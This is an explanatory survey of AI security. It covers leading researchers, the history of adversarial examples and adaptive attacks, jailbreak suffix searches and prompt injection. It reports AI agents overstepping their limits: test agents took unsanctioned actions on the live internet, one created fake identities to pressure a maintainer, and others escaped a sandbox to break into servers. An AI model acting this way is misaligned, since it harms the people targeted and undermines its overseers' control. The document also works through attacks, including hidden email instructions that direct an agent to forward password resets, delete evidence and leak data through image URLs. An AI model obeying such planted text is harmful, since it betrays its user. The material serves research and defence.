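# Key thinkers in AI security: who they are, what they argue and where they disagree

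## What AI security covers and who has shaped it

AI security is the study of people who attack AI systems, people who use AI to attack other targets, and AI systems that break into computers they were not told to enter. The field grew out of computer security and machine learning. It became an everyday worry for companies after 2022, when they began to connect language models to their email, files and code.

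Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who lectures on public policy at Harvard, made this three-way division in a keynote at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, on 7 August 2026. He later adapted the speech into *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). A case of each kind occurred in 2026.

In February, an unknown intruder reportedly hacked an AI system by planting instructions for a bot that sorted problem reports at Cline, the maker of a coding assistant. The intruder obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software and released an unauthorised version, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Criminals have also hacked with AI. They used ARTEX, a free program that steers language models through the stages of a break-in, to take personal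 information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). AI has also hacked by itself, in tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) relays the finding that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

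These categories overlap. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its operators connect one. The FBI found that they mostly chose a cheap family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because those models showed no observable guardrails when the operator described the job as penetration testing (an attack that the target's owner has agreed to). A criminal who wants to hack with a stricter model has to trick it into helping first.

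It is even less clear what counts as AI hacking by itself. A Washington Post analysis, relayed by enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, notes that people set the goals both in the ARTEX thefts and in the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, where about 700 agents got out of a test environment and broke into the company's servers. Researchers had told those agents to find and exploit software flaws, but had not foreseen or authorised the escape and break-in. Schneier mostly agrees. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it takes responsibility away from whoever wrote the prompt, and he prefers to compare such agents to genies. On either account, the ARTEX thefts differ from the British test runs in whether the person who set the task wanted the victim attacked.

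Schneier thinks that attacks on AI systems matter least of the three, and that AI hacking on its own is "potentially the most destabilizing". The second claim is largely a forecast, since he means AI that finds loopholes in tax law and financial regulation as well as in software. Researchers have still mapped attacks on AI systems better than the other two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy devoted to these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

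### Models, agents, flaws and attackers

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds a fragment and repeats. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, first using a large body of writing and then using examples of the behaviour they want, including refusing certain requests.

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the user wants summarised as one run of text, which creates a security problem. Nothing in that format forces the model to treat the web page only as material to summarise, so if a stranger has written an instruction into the page, the model may carry it out. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog has 163 posts on the subject, named this attack prompt injection in 2022.

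A language model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools. Given a goal, the model writes a command, such as a search or an instruction to send an email. Ordinary software runs the command and appends the result to the text, which the model reads before writing the next command. Vassilev and colleagues define agents by their "self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". Because agents can act, a planted instruction that would only make a chatbot write something foolish may make an agent send somebody's files away.

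A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the working method that uses it. In Schneier's tax example, a loophole in the tax code is the vulnerability, and the avoidance scheme an accountant builds on it is the exploit. He defines a hack as "something that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers". At Cline, the vulnerability was a bot that read text from strangers and could be used, through several further steps, to reach the publishing credentials, and the exploit began with the planted text.

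A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do, and it is needed to judge whether a system is secure. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle. For an assistant that reads a company's email, the attacker in one threat model is an outsider who wants confidential files and can send the company messages but cannot see inside the model. The attack to worry about in this case is prompt injection. In another threat model, the attacker is an employee who types requests directly and wants something the developer trained the model to refuse. An input that gets it is called a jailbreak. A defence against one of these attackers may do nothing to stop the other.

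### Worst cases and averages

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by the share of randomly chosen, held-out examples it gets right. That share predicts future accuracy fairly well as long as future inputs resemble those examples, but an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. If a filter misses one malicious message in a hundred, the attacker looks for the kind it misses and sends only that kind.

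Even an attacker who tries things blindly is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after a hundred attempts and more than 99% after five hundred. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stopped a message yesterday will probably stop the same message today, which lowers the attacker's odds, but the attacker also learns from what failed, which raises them.

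The two habits of mind lead to different readings of the British test runs. A security engineer would focus on the ten runs out of 122 that involved unsanctioned action on the live internet, even though the 92% without any would be a respectable score on many tests. According to Schneier, in the most serious case an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer caught the code and refused it.

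In security, the "worst case" is the worst outcome that an attacker within the threat model could bring about with the resources that attacker would be willing to use. Someone with unlimited time can guess any password, but nobody concludes from this that passwords are useless. Two competent people can disagree about whether the same system is secure because they have different attackers in mind.

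### Three professional traditions

The people who shaped these arguments come mostly from academic machine learning, software security, or policy analysis and public commentary. They accept different things as evidence, which explains some of their disagreements.

Academic researchers who attack models want a measurement under stated conditions or, better, a proof. In *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues record a week-long meeting of such researchers in November 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon University presented experiments showing that swapping words in a prompt for synonyms raised the likelihood that a model would mention a chosen brand, political entity or nation by up to 78%. People in a user study could not tell the altered prompts from unaltered ones. Eric Wong of the University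 of Pennsylvania presented a theoretical result that, given how language models process text, some jailbreak can always defeat the rules a model is following.

The numbers are only as reliable as the experimental set-up behind them, as the researchers acknowledge. Giovanni Apruzzese of Reykjavik University complained at the same meeting that studies of phishing detection rely on collections of emails up to 20 years old. Proofs are scarcer than numbers, and Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research told the seminar that a theory of language models as rich as the one for older machine learning "seems out of reach for the foreseeable future".

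Software-security practitioners want to see an attack work on a product that people use. Johann Rehberger, who directs a red team (a group that attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses) at the games company Electronic Arts, published a vulnerability report every day in August 2025, on ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and other products, according to HRExaminer's *A Guide to Key Thinkers in AI Security*. The security researcher Adnan Khan confirmed the prompt-injection flaw at Cline on a copy of the company's code repository rather than the original. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work or whether criminals will try it.

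Practitioners also argue from events. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) begin *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* with a series of incidents from one summer. In one, the AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a service through which outsiders report flaws to companies, after submitting more than a thousand flaws. That is striking evidence of volume, but a leaderboard place is a poor guide to how much damage the flaws could have done.

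Policy analysts and public commentators work from incentives, institutional history and comparison with older technologies. Schneier argues that an AI might cheat without anyone noticing, and uses Volkswagen as his example. Its engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it, and the cheating went on for years before regulators caught the company in 2015. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, argues in Blaze Media's *‘AI is getting a lot smarter and we are not’* (2026) that attackers have a labour advantage, because they can set many agents on many websites at once while repairs wait for engineers. Such arguments can address dangers that no experiment has measured yet, but they are weak evidence of how likely those dangers are. The Volkswagen case makes undetected cheating by an AI believable without showing how common it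 will be.

### Who is who

Each of the eighteen people below introduced a term, an attack, a defence or an argument that others in the field adopted or disputed. This criterion favours people who publish in English. It leaves out security staff who cannot discuss their work and the lesser-known members of teams whose papers carry one famous name. The year after each job title is the date of the source for it, and some people will have changed jobs since.

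| Person | Post | Main contribution | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Anthropic (2026) | Broke many published defences; showed that models can leak training data | A defence counts only after a serious attempt to break it |
| Florian Tramèr | ETH Zurich (2025) | Attacks on defences and on the privacy of training data | Weak tests make defences look better than they are |
| David Wagner | University of California, Berkeley (2025) | Early tests of defences; training methods against prompt injection | Models can learn to keep instructions and data further apart |
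| Edoardo Debenedetti | ETH Zurich (2025) | A test suite for attacks on agents; a design that confines a deceived agent | Guarantees should come from the software around the model |
| Ilia Shumailov | AI Sequrity Company (2025) | Attacks on training; defences for agents | Secure the whole system, since the model alone cannot be trusted |
| Kai Greshake | Saarland University (2023) | Led the 2023 paper on injection through documents and web pages | Anything a model reads can carry an attack |
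| Simon Willison | Independent (2026) | Named prompt injection and the "lethal trifecta" of agent features | A filter that stops most attacks is not good enough |
| Johann Rehberger | Electronic Arts (2026) | Working attacks on dozens of AI products | Treat a model's output as untrusted |
| Gary McGraw | Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2025) | Risk analysis of how language models are designed | Build security in at the start; late testing cannot add it |
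| Thomas Ptacek | Fly.io (2025) | Essays on coding agents and the search for software flaws | Agents will change how exploits get made and what they cost |
| Heather Adkins | Google (2026) | Warnings about AI agents that hack, from inside a large defender | Attackers gain unless defenders adopt AI too |
| Gadi Evron | Knostic (2025) | Co-wrote the 2025 essay with Adkins and Schneier | Security teams need AI to keep pace |
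| Bruce Schneier | Harvard Kennedy School (2025) | The three-way division; hacking as a feature of all rule systems | AI that hacks unasked may be the most destabilising danger |
| Barath Raghavan | University of Southern California (2025) | Essays with Schneier on why prompt injection persists | Models lack the sense of context that protects people from tricks |
| Sella Nevo | RAND (2024) | Led a study of how to protect model weights from theft | Developers are not ready for the most capable state attackers |
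| Arvind Narayanan | Princeton University (2025) | The case for treating AI as a normal technology | Safety depends on how people use a model, so most defences belong outside it |
| Sayash Kapoor | Princeton University (2025) | A framework for judging the risks of openly released models | Count only the risk a model adds to what already exists |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Palisade Research (2026) | Public demonstrations of dangerous model behaviour | AI speeds up attacks faster than people can repair software |

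Other lists of key thinkers would differ from this one. HRExaminer, a publication for people who buy personnel software, profiles seven, of whom Willison, Rehberger, Carlini, Greshake and Schneier appear above. The other two are Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, and Steve Wilson, who founded a widely used ranking of the top ten risks in language-model applications. The list suits readers who worry mainly about job applicants hiding instructions in résumés. It includes nobody for their work on stolen model weights.

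Several people in the table have employers with a stake in the argument. Carlini works for Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models. Adkins, who warns that defenders need AI, is a vice-president at Google, which sells both AI models and security services. Evron's company, Knostic, sells security products for businesses that use AI, and Shumailov left Google DeepMind for an AI-security company. Ladish formerly worked on security at Anthropic and now leads a non-profit that exists to warn about AI. People with different interests also appear together in public. In AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34*, the August 2026 panel on releasing powerful models included Adkins, Schneier and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security.

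None of this makes the claims false, and developers' employees see models and attack records that outsiders never will. But it does affect which claims readers can check. Anyone with the same product can repeat Rehberger's attacks until the vendor fixes the flaw, regardless of who employs him. When a developer describes what an unreleased model did in its own tests, outsiders usually have to rely on the company's account.

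## Inputs built to fool a model, and the rule that defences must face adaptive attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer an attacker wants. Researchers were building such inputs for spam filters and image classifiers years before companies connected language models to their email. People trying to protect language models from attack have since repeated several mistakes that this earlier work exposed.

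### Evading a malware filter

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari in Italy and his colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017). These programs count certain keywords in a file's structure, turn the counts into a score and block the file if the score is too high. The researchers used the score's gradient, which shows, for each count, how much the score would rise or fall if that count went up slightly. They made the change that lowered the score fastest, recomputed the gradient and repeated this, up to a limit on the number of changes.

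The attackers could only add keywords, since removing objects tends to corrupt a PDF. Against a linear detector, which multiplies each keyword's count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, five to ten additions nearly always worked. When the attackers had no copy of the detector, they trained a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labelled, and attacks built on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often.

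Neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple calculations, looked much safer at first. For most malicious files, small changes barely affected the network's score, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped. The attack began to work when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, which showed that the network had been easy to fool all along.

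In the same year, a group led by Christian Szegedy at Google found the weakness in image recognition and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a label of their choosing (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*). They found a barely visible change that worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. One well-known network labelled every photograph in one altered set as an ostrich.

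Random noise did far less damage than changes designed to fool the model. On handwritten digits, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, a typical designed change of 0.058 per pixel made one small network misread every digit it had trained on, while random noise of 0.1 caused it no errors. Average accuracy, even on noisy pictures, was therefore almost no guide to the worst case.

Between 2% and 87% of the altered digits also fooled other models, depending on the pair of models. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can therefore use a different one to develop an attack.

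### Many small changes that add up

Most explanations of adversarial examples at the time were based on the complex, non-linear calculations inside neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like plain sums, in which thousands of tiny changes can all push the result the same way. Ian Goodfellow had worked on Szegedy's earlier paper while at the University of Montreal and had since moved to Google.

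Suppose a toy classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. A photograph scores 6. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody would see. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 10, so the total falls to −4 and the classifier no longer answers "panda".

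If the attacker had brightened and darkened pixels at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the total would typically have moved by about 0.1. The number of pixels matters just as much, because in an image of 100 pixels even perfectly chosen changes of 0.01 could shift the total by only 0.1.

A real network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker computes a gradient instead. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method builds the altered image *x′* in one step:

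*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's weights. *J* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives how much the loss would change for each pixel if that pixel got brighter. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, and *ε* sets how far every pixel moves.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with *ε* at 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable. A network that normally misclassified about 1% of digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Because the method takes little computation, they could generate new attacks throughout training and teach the network the right labels for them. This adversarial training cut the error rate on attacks to 17.9%, although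 the test used attacks from the same one-step method.

### Training against the worst case

Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT showed that a one-step attack was too easy a test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that a network could learn to cope with large one-step changes and still have no resistance to an attacker who took several smaller steps. They wrote the defender's real goal as one formula:

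min over *θ* of 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

In the square brackets, the attacker looks for the change *δ* to the image that makes the loss *L* as high as possible. *L* plays the same role as Goodfellow's cost. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. 𝔼 is the average of that worst case over all pictures and labels, and the outer minimum means that the defender chooses weights *θ* to keep this average low. *S* is a threat model in mathematical form, and the formula does not cover changes outside it.

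Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes a small gradient step, resets any pixel that has changed by more than the limit to that limit, and repeats. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and it kept ending at about the same loss. This led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, which the experiments support but don't prove.

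Mądry and colleagues tested the approach on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. Their network classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. The same design reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures when trained only on those, so the protection lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points. They called the result "still far from satisfactory", but they believed secure networks were within reach and publicly challenged others to break theirs.

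### Published defences, tested again

David Wagner supervised Nicholas Carlini's doctorate at Berkeley. Carlini later spent several years at Google before joining Anthropic. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them by writing a loss function suited to each.

The following year Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye of MIT examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the three researchers found that seven of the defences worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, sometimes without their designers intending it. They beat six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. As with Biggio's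 PDF files, the adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them.

Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow had helped design, was one of the seven. It turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged but computed gradients through a smooth approximation of it. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone achieved.

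Another defence resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position inside a border. Its designers had considered an attack that accounted for far more of the possible sizes and positions, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging the gradient over random draws of size and position. Their attack reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 32.8% under the designers' own strongest attack.

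Only Mądry's adversarial training and a close relative of it came through with their claims intact, and the relative had claimed much less.

Sometimes a test's own results show that it was too weak. If an attacker may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range, they can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues noticed that one earlier paper reported 70% accuracy under an even looser limit. Accuracy that high means the test's attack is broken, regardless of how good the defence is.

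Athalye and colleagues concluded that a defence must face an adaptive attack, which they define as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified". The attacker knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. This is necessary because, in Mądry's formula, a weak attack underestimates the inner maximum and so makes the defence look stronger than it is. Even when an attack fails, somebody else may find a better one, and a single success can refute a claim of security.

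The rule still lets a designer assume that the attacker cannot obtain the model's weights, as long as the designer states this in the threat model. Athalye and colleagues thought designers should assume at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can send it queries.

Designers soon adopted the rule, at least nominally. The share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, then at Stanford, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. This time Mądry was among the attackers. They cut the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the published figures, and most of the defences gave no more protection than a baseline model.

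Almost all the designers had tried to attack their own defences. Many had reused an attack that beat an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that did not correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search would not have found an input that fooled it. One defence deliberately scrambled the gradient by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, two years after Athalye's paper had explained why that was a problem.

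Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with simpler attacks than the designers had used. They concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks, because a person has to study each defence and work out where it might fail. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't estimate how many published defences would fail. But twelve of the thirteen design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other never replied.

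### From pixels to words

In 2023 Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Zico Kolter, a professor there who joined OpenAI's board a year later, applied the method to language models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which they wrote with Carlini and three others, is about models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests.

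The attacker adds a short string of text to a request that the model would normally refuse. A program searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, in the hope that it will go on to comply. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the program can use the gradient only to pick out promising replacements, which it then has to test to find the best. The finished string usually looks like gibberish, but this hardly matters because the attacker types it in and has nobody to hide it from. Some strings that the group developed on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, also worked on commercial chatbots.

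In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that the search takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total, for a string of only 20 tokens (the fragments in which a model reads text). Goodfellow's attack on an image needed a single gradient. Nasr and colleagues also describe automated attacks of this family as slow and hard to tune, and report that skilled people routinely do better through creative trial and error. With images, by contrast, simple programs broke defences far better than any person could.

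Zou and Kolter's group showed that a systematic search could defeat refusal training, but their search program was a poor test of new defences. Nasr and colleagues complain that designers run the program unchanged, or replay a fixed list of old jailbreaks, and then report that almost no attacks succeeded. They consider this worse than the practice of a decade earlier. They tailored their own attacks to twelve language-model defences and broke all of them.

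### What real attackers do

Goodfellow also criticised the field he had helped to start. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and three co-authors argued that the usual threat model, an invisible change to a given picture, rarely matches a real attacker's situation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can use any picture that serves the purpose, and has no reason to stay within 8 brightness levels of a particular one.

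Giovanni Apruzzese, who complained at Dagstuhl about outdated phishing data, had earlier co-written *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). He and his co-authors draw on industry practice to argue that criminals get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks, and that researchers should include the attacker's costs in their threat models. Biggio's experiment lends this some support, because a patient criminal could have found his gradient attack on a linear detector by trial and error. The attack amounted to adding the most heavily weighted keyword repeatedly until it reached a cap, then moving on to the next.

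The disagreement over cost is real. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker a large computing budget, and they would not call a defence secure if a computing cluster could overcome it in a day. For a criminal with one phishing page, a day on a cluster may cost more than the page earns. Still, the evidence from practice mostly covers what attackers did while inexpensive attacks worked, so it is a weaker guide to what they would do once defenders had blocked those attacks. The rule about adaptive attacks applies despite this objection, because a phisher who tries variants until one gets through is also adapting to the defence.

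An invisible change to an image would now be useful to an attacker in at least one setting. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) concede that stickers and other crude means often work. But they point out that people now ask chatbots whether a news photograph is real or a medicine is safe, and assume that the chatbot is processing the same picture they see. If someone has altered the picture, the model can give an answer that fits what it detects but not what the user sees. In one demonstration, a model described a drug known to cause birth defects as generally safe to take in pregnancy.

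Zhang and colleagues used projected gradient descent to build attacks on public image models and relied on those attacks carrying over to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial systems. In hundreds of trials on six models, they tried to make the model mistake one person for another or to get sexual images past a filter, and they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. Training a model to refuse bad requests does not stop these attacks, because the input does not register as a bad request.

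The attack has limits that more computing power would not remove. For example, if the user asks who died today and the model can check the news, no altered photograph will make it name somebody who is alive. The work, a demonstration by Tramèr and other researchers, shows that old techniques still succeed against models from early 2026, but it does not show that criminals have adopted them.

### Problems that are harder to state

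Carlini and Tramèr have become more pessimistic about the field as a whole. In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), they and their co-authors warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They describe resistance to tiny pixel changes as a toy problem, yet it remains largely unsolved after ten years of research.

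Researchers studying images could agree on what counted as an attack. The attacker changed each pixel by no more than a stated amount, and succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. With a language model, the attacker can usually type anything, and somebody has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that even the boundary of the problem is unclear. For example, a user who types in a harmful passage and gets the model to repeat it has made the model produce harmful text, but has hardly found a weakness.

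Without a precise definition of harm, defenders have no equivalent of Mądry's formula to minimise. They instead train models against attacks they already know, or add filters, and nobody can calculate how much security either provides.

Measuring the results has also become harder. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. A designer could build the same judge into the defence and block every answer it classifies as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge missed. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

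Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand attacks work on small, precisely stated problems, as they did with pixel changes, because a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve vaguer ones. They also report a counterargument that resisting jailbreaks might be easier than making an image classifier robust, since a classifier must remain able to give every label in the right circumstances, while a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour in all circumstances. Others hold that several imperfect safeguards together could make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate. Rando and colleagues accept demonstrations on loosely defined problems when the aim is to show that a real product can be broken, provided the potential harm is clear and immediate.

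## Prompt injection

The planted text in a prompt injection is usually a few sentences of plain English, unlike the gibberish strings that Zou and Kolter's program searched for. An attacker needs no programming skill to write it.

### One run of text

Riley Goodside, whom The Decoder describes as a data scientist, showed the weakness on Twitter in September 2022. He told GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore that instruction and print a taunt, which the model did. Goodside then added a long warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but it printed the taunt again.

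Simon Willison named the attack the next day. He is a British programmer who co-created Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and founded the data project Datasette, according to RedMonk. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he compared Goodside's trick to SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. A careless programmer might write a website that looks up customers by joining the fixed text of a command to whatever a visitor types in the name box. A visitor can then type a quotation mark, which ends the name, followed by a command to delete the table of customers, and the database carries out both commands. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the name separately. The database treats anything in the gap as a name,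 even if it looks like a command.

Willison wanted something similar for GPT-3, with separate inputs for the instruction and the material. OpenAI already offered a model with two such inputs, but text in the second could still take over the model. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post that separating the two was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" given how current models are built.

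A database parses commands using a fixed grammar, and a language model has no equivalent. Even if a product has separate fields for instructions and documents, the model receives a single sequence of text, and a marker that shows where the document begins is just more text. Developers can train a model to give less weight to text after the marker, which makes attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. They can't simply train it to ignore every instruction in a document, because a user who asks an agent to deal with a colleague's email often wants it to do what the colleague asks.

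Goodside soon tried putting the untrusted sentence in quotation marks and requiring the answer in a fixed format. This approach looked promising until Brian Mastenbrook wrote text that imitated the end of the quotation and the start of a new task.

Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security told the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026 that nobody had solved prompt injection, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

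### From taunts to theft

Willison claims credit only for the name. "I did not discover the vulnerability", he wrote in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). By its own account, the AI company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Goodside's posts. It published this claim only on 22 September, in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Both accounts could be true, since Preamble could have found the flaw first and Goodside could have made it widely known later.

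People who had never heard of SQL injection assumed that "prompt injection" meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is jailbreaking. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker.

Early cases encouraged that view. Days after Goodside's posts, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work, and strangers quickly got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the US president. In these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly, and the victim was the company that deployed it.

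In February 2023, Kai Greshake, then at Saarland University in Germany, and his colleagues described a more dangerous version, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions on a web page or in a document, without ever prompting the model directly, and the victim is the user whose model reads them. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open, and warned that planted text could spread from one person's assistant to another's.

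Suppose Anna asks an agent to summarise her morning's email, and the agent can search, read, send and delete messages. One message looks like a newsletter but has an extra paragraph in white letters on a white background. Anna can't see this paragraph, but the model receives the text without its colours. It contains instructions for the agent to find any password-reset messages, forward them to an outside address and delete the evidence.

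After reading the messages, the model should write a summary, but if the attack works, it writes a search command instead. The software runs the search as it would any other and adds the results to the text. The model then writes a command to forward the messages, another to delete the copies, and finally the summary Anna asked for. If the attacker has just requested those password resets, they can use the links to take over her accounts.

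In this attack, the agent runs only commands that it has permission to run, and nobody guesses a password or breaks any software. Taking away the agent's permission to send email would not prevent the theft, because the attacker could use the planted paragraph to tell the model to end the summary with a picture whose web address contains the stolen text. To display the picture, Anna's computer has to request that address from the attacker's server, which logs the request. Willison says researchers have reported this trick dozens of times, and he lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot among the affected products.

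In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar theft on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It used an agent that could read both public problem reports and its user's private projects. The researchers posted a report saying that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking for a list of the author's other work. The agent published a description of the private projects, one of which contained plans for a move to South America.

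### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak data in this way when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Anna's email tool alone provides all three. Other users create the combination without noticing, by connecting several tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools.

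Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An agent without private data has nothing to steal, and an agent that reads only trusted material never receives the attacker's instructions. An agent that can't communicate externally may still follow those instructions, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

Willison considers this the only reliable remedy, because every alternative depends on the model or a filter being right every time. He argues that if protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, criminals would have emptied our bank accounts decades ago.

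The Economist proposed a different approach in September 2025. It wanted AI engineers to allow for failure, as Victorian engineers did when they built bridges stronger than necessary because they could not trust their iron. In his archive *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison agrees that language models are unpredictable but thinks the comparison fails for security, because an attacker searches for a model's weak spots, while weak spots in iron cause trouble by chance.

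He recommends removing the assistant's ability to send data out, because an assistant that can't read its user's files or anything from outside is not much use. Companies have usually fixed reported flaws this way, and in 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outgoing requests.

However, it is easy to overlook a route by which an agent can leak data. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, allowed its agent's answers to load images only from approved web addresses. But the company had let the registration of one approved address expire, so security researchers registered it and showed that they could receive customer data there.

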